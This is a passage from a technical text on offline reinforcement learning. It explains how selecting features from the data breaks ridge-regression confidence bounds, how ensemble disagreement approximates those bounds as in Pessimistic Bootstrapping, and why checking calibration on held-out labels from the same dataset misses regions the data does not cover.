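Even selecting one feature from a list can break the bound. Suppose 100 labels are pure noise with standard deviation 1, and an analyst has a million candidate features with random values of 1 or −1. The analyst keeps the feature that correlates best with the labels and runs a ridge regression on it with λ = 1. The true coefficient is 0, but the fitted one is typically about 0.49 in size. This error exceeds 0.42, the bound for a feature chosen in advance when S = 1 and δ = 0.05.

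The simplest fix is to learn the features from half the labels and run the regression on the other half, which makes the widths about √2 times larger. The bound then holds if the reward is linear in the learned features. Otherwise, it must include the misfit term ε√n·σ. With a finite list of M feature maps, the learner can instead use all the labels for both steps and divide δ by M, which adds 2 log M to the expression under the square root in α. For the million candidates, the error bound rises to 0.71.

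Many practical methods replace the width with the disagreement between several networks, as the PDS experiments did. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in linear MDPs the two measure the same thing. The connection is easiest to see in ridge regression with noise of variance 1. Each member of the ensemble adds fresh Gaussian noise zᵢ to every label and draws a random starting parameter θ₀ with covariance I/λ. It then minimises

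Σᵢ (φᵢᵀθ − rᵢ − zᵢ)² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Given the data, the solutions have covariance Λ⁻¹(Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ + λI)Λ⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹, so the standard deviation of their predictions at any pair is exactly σ. With ten members, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter.

The random starting parameter is essential. If every member shrinks towards zero instead, all of them predict 0 in the unlabelled third direction of the running example, so their disagreement is zero in the direction with the largest width. Different random initialisations play a similar role in a neural ensemble. Bai and colleagues trained ten such networks on 60 points in a plane and found that their disagreement rose smoothly with distance from the data.

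They found that this was not enough for full reinforcement learning problems, even with a penalty on the size of the weights. Their method therefore also trains on actions that the current policy would take in recorded states, whether or not the dataset contains them. The target for such an action is the network's own prediction minus a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement, cut off at zero. The multiple starts large and decreases during training. In a linear MDP, these artificial records have a similar effect to the ridge penalty. The method outperformed earlier ones on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks, but its theoretical guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

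A developer can test an ensemble's calibration by dividing its errors on held-out labels by its disagreement, after allowing for label noise. But if the held-out labels come from the same dataset, the test covers only regions with data. In the three-direction example, nine in ten test labels would be in the first direction and none in the third, so an ensemble whose members agreed on a wrong value for the third direction would pass.
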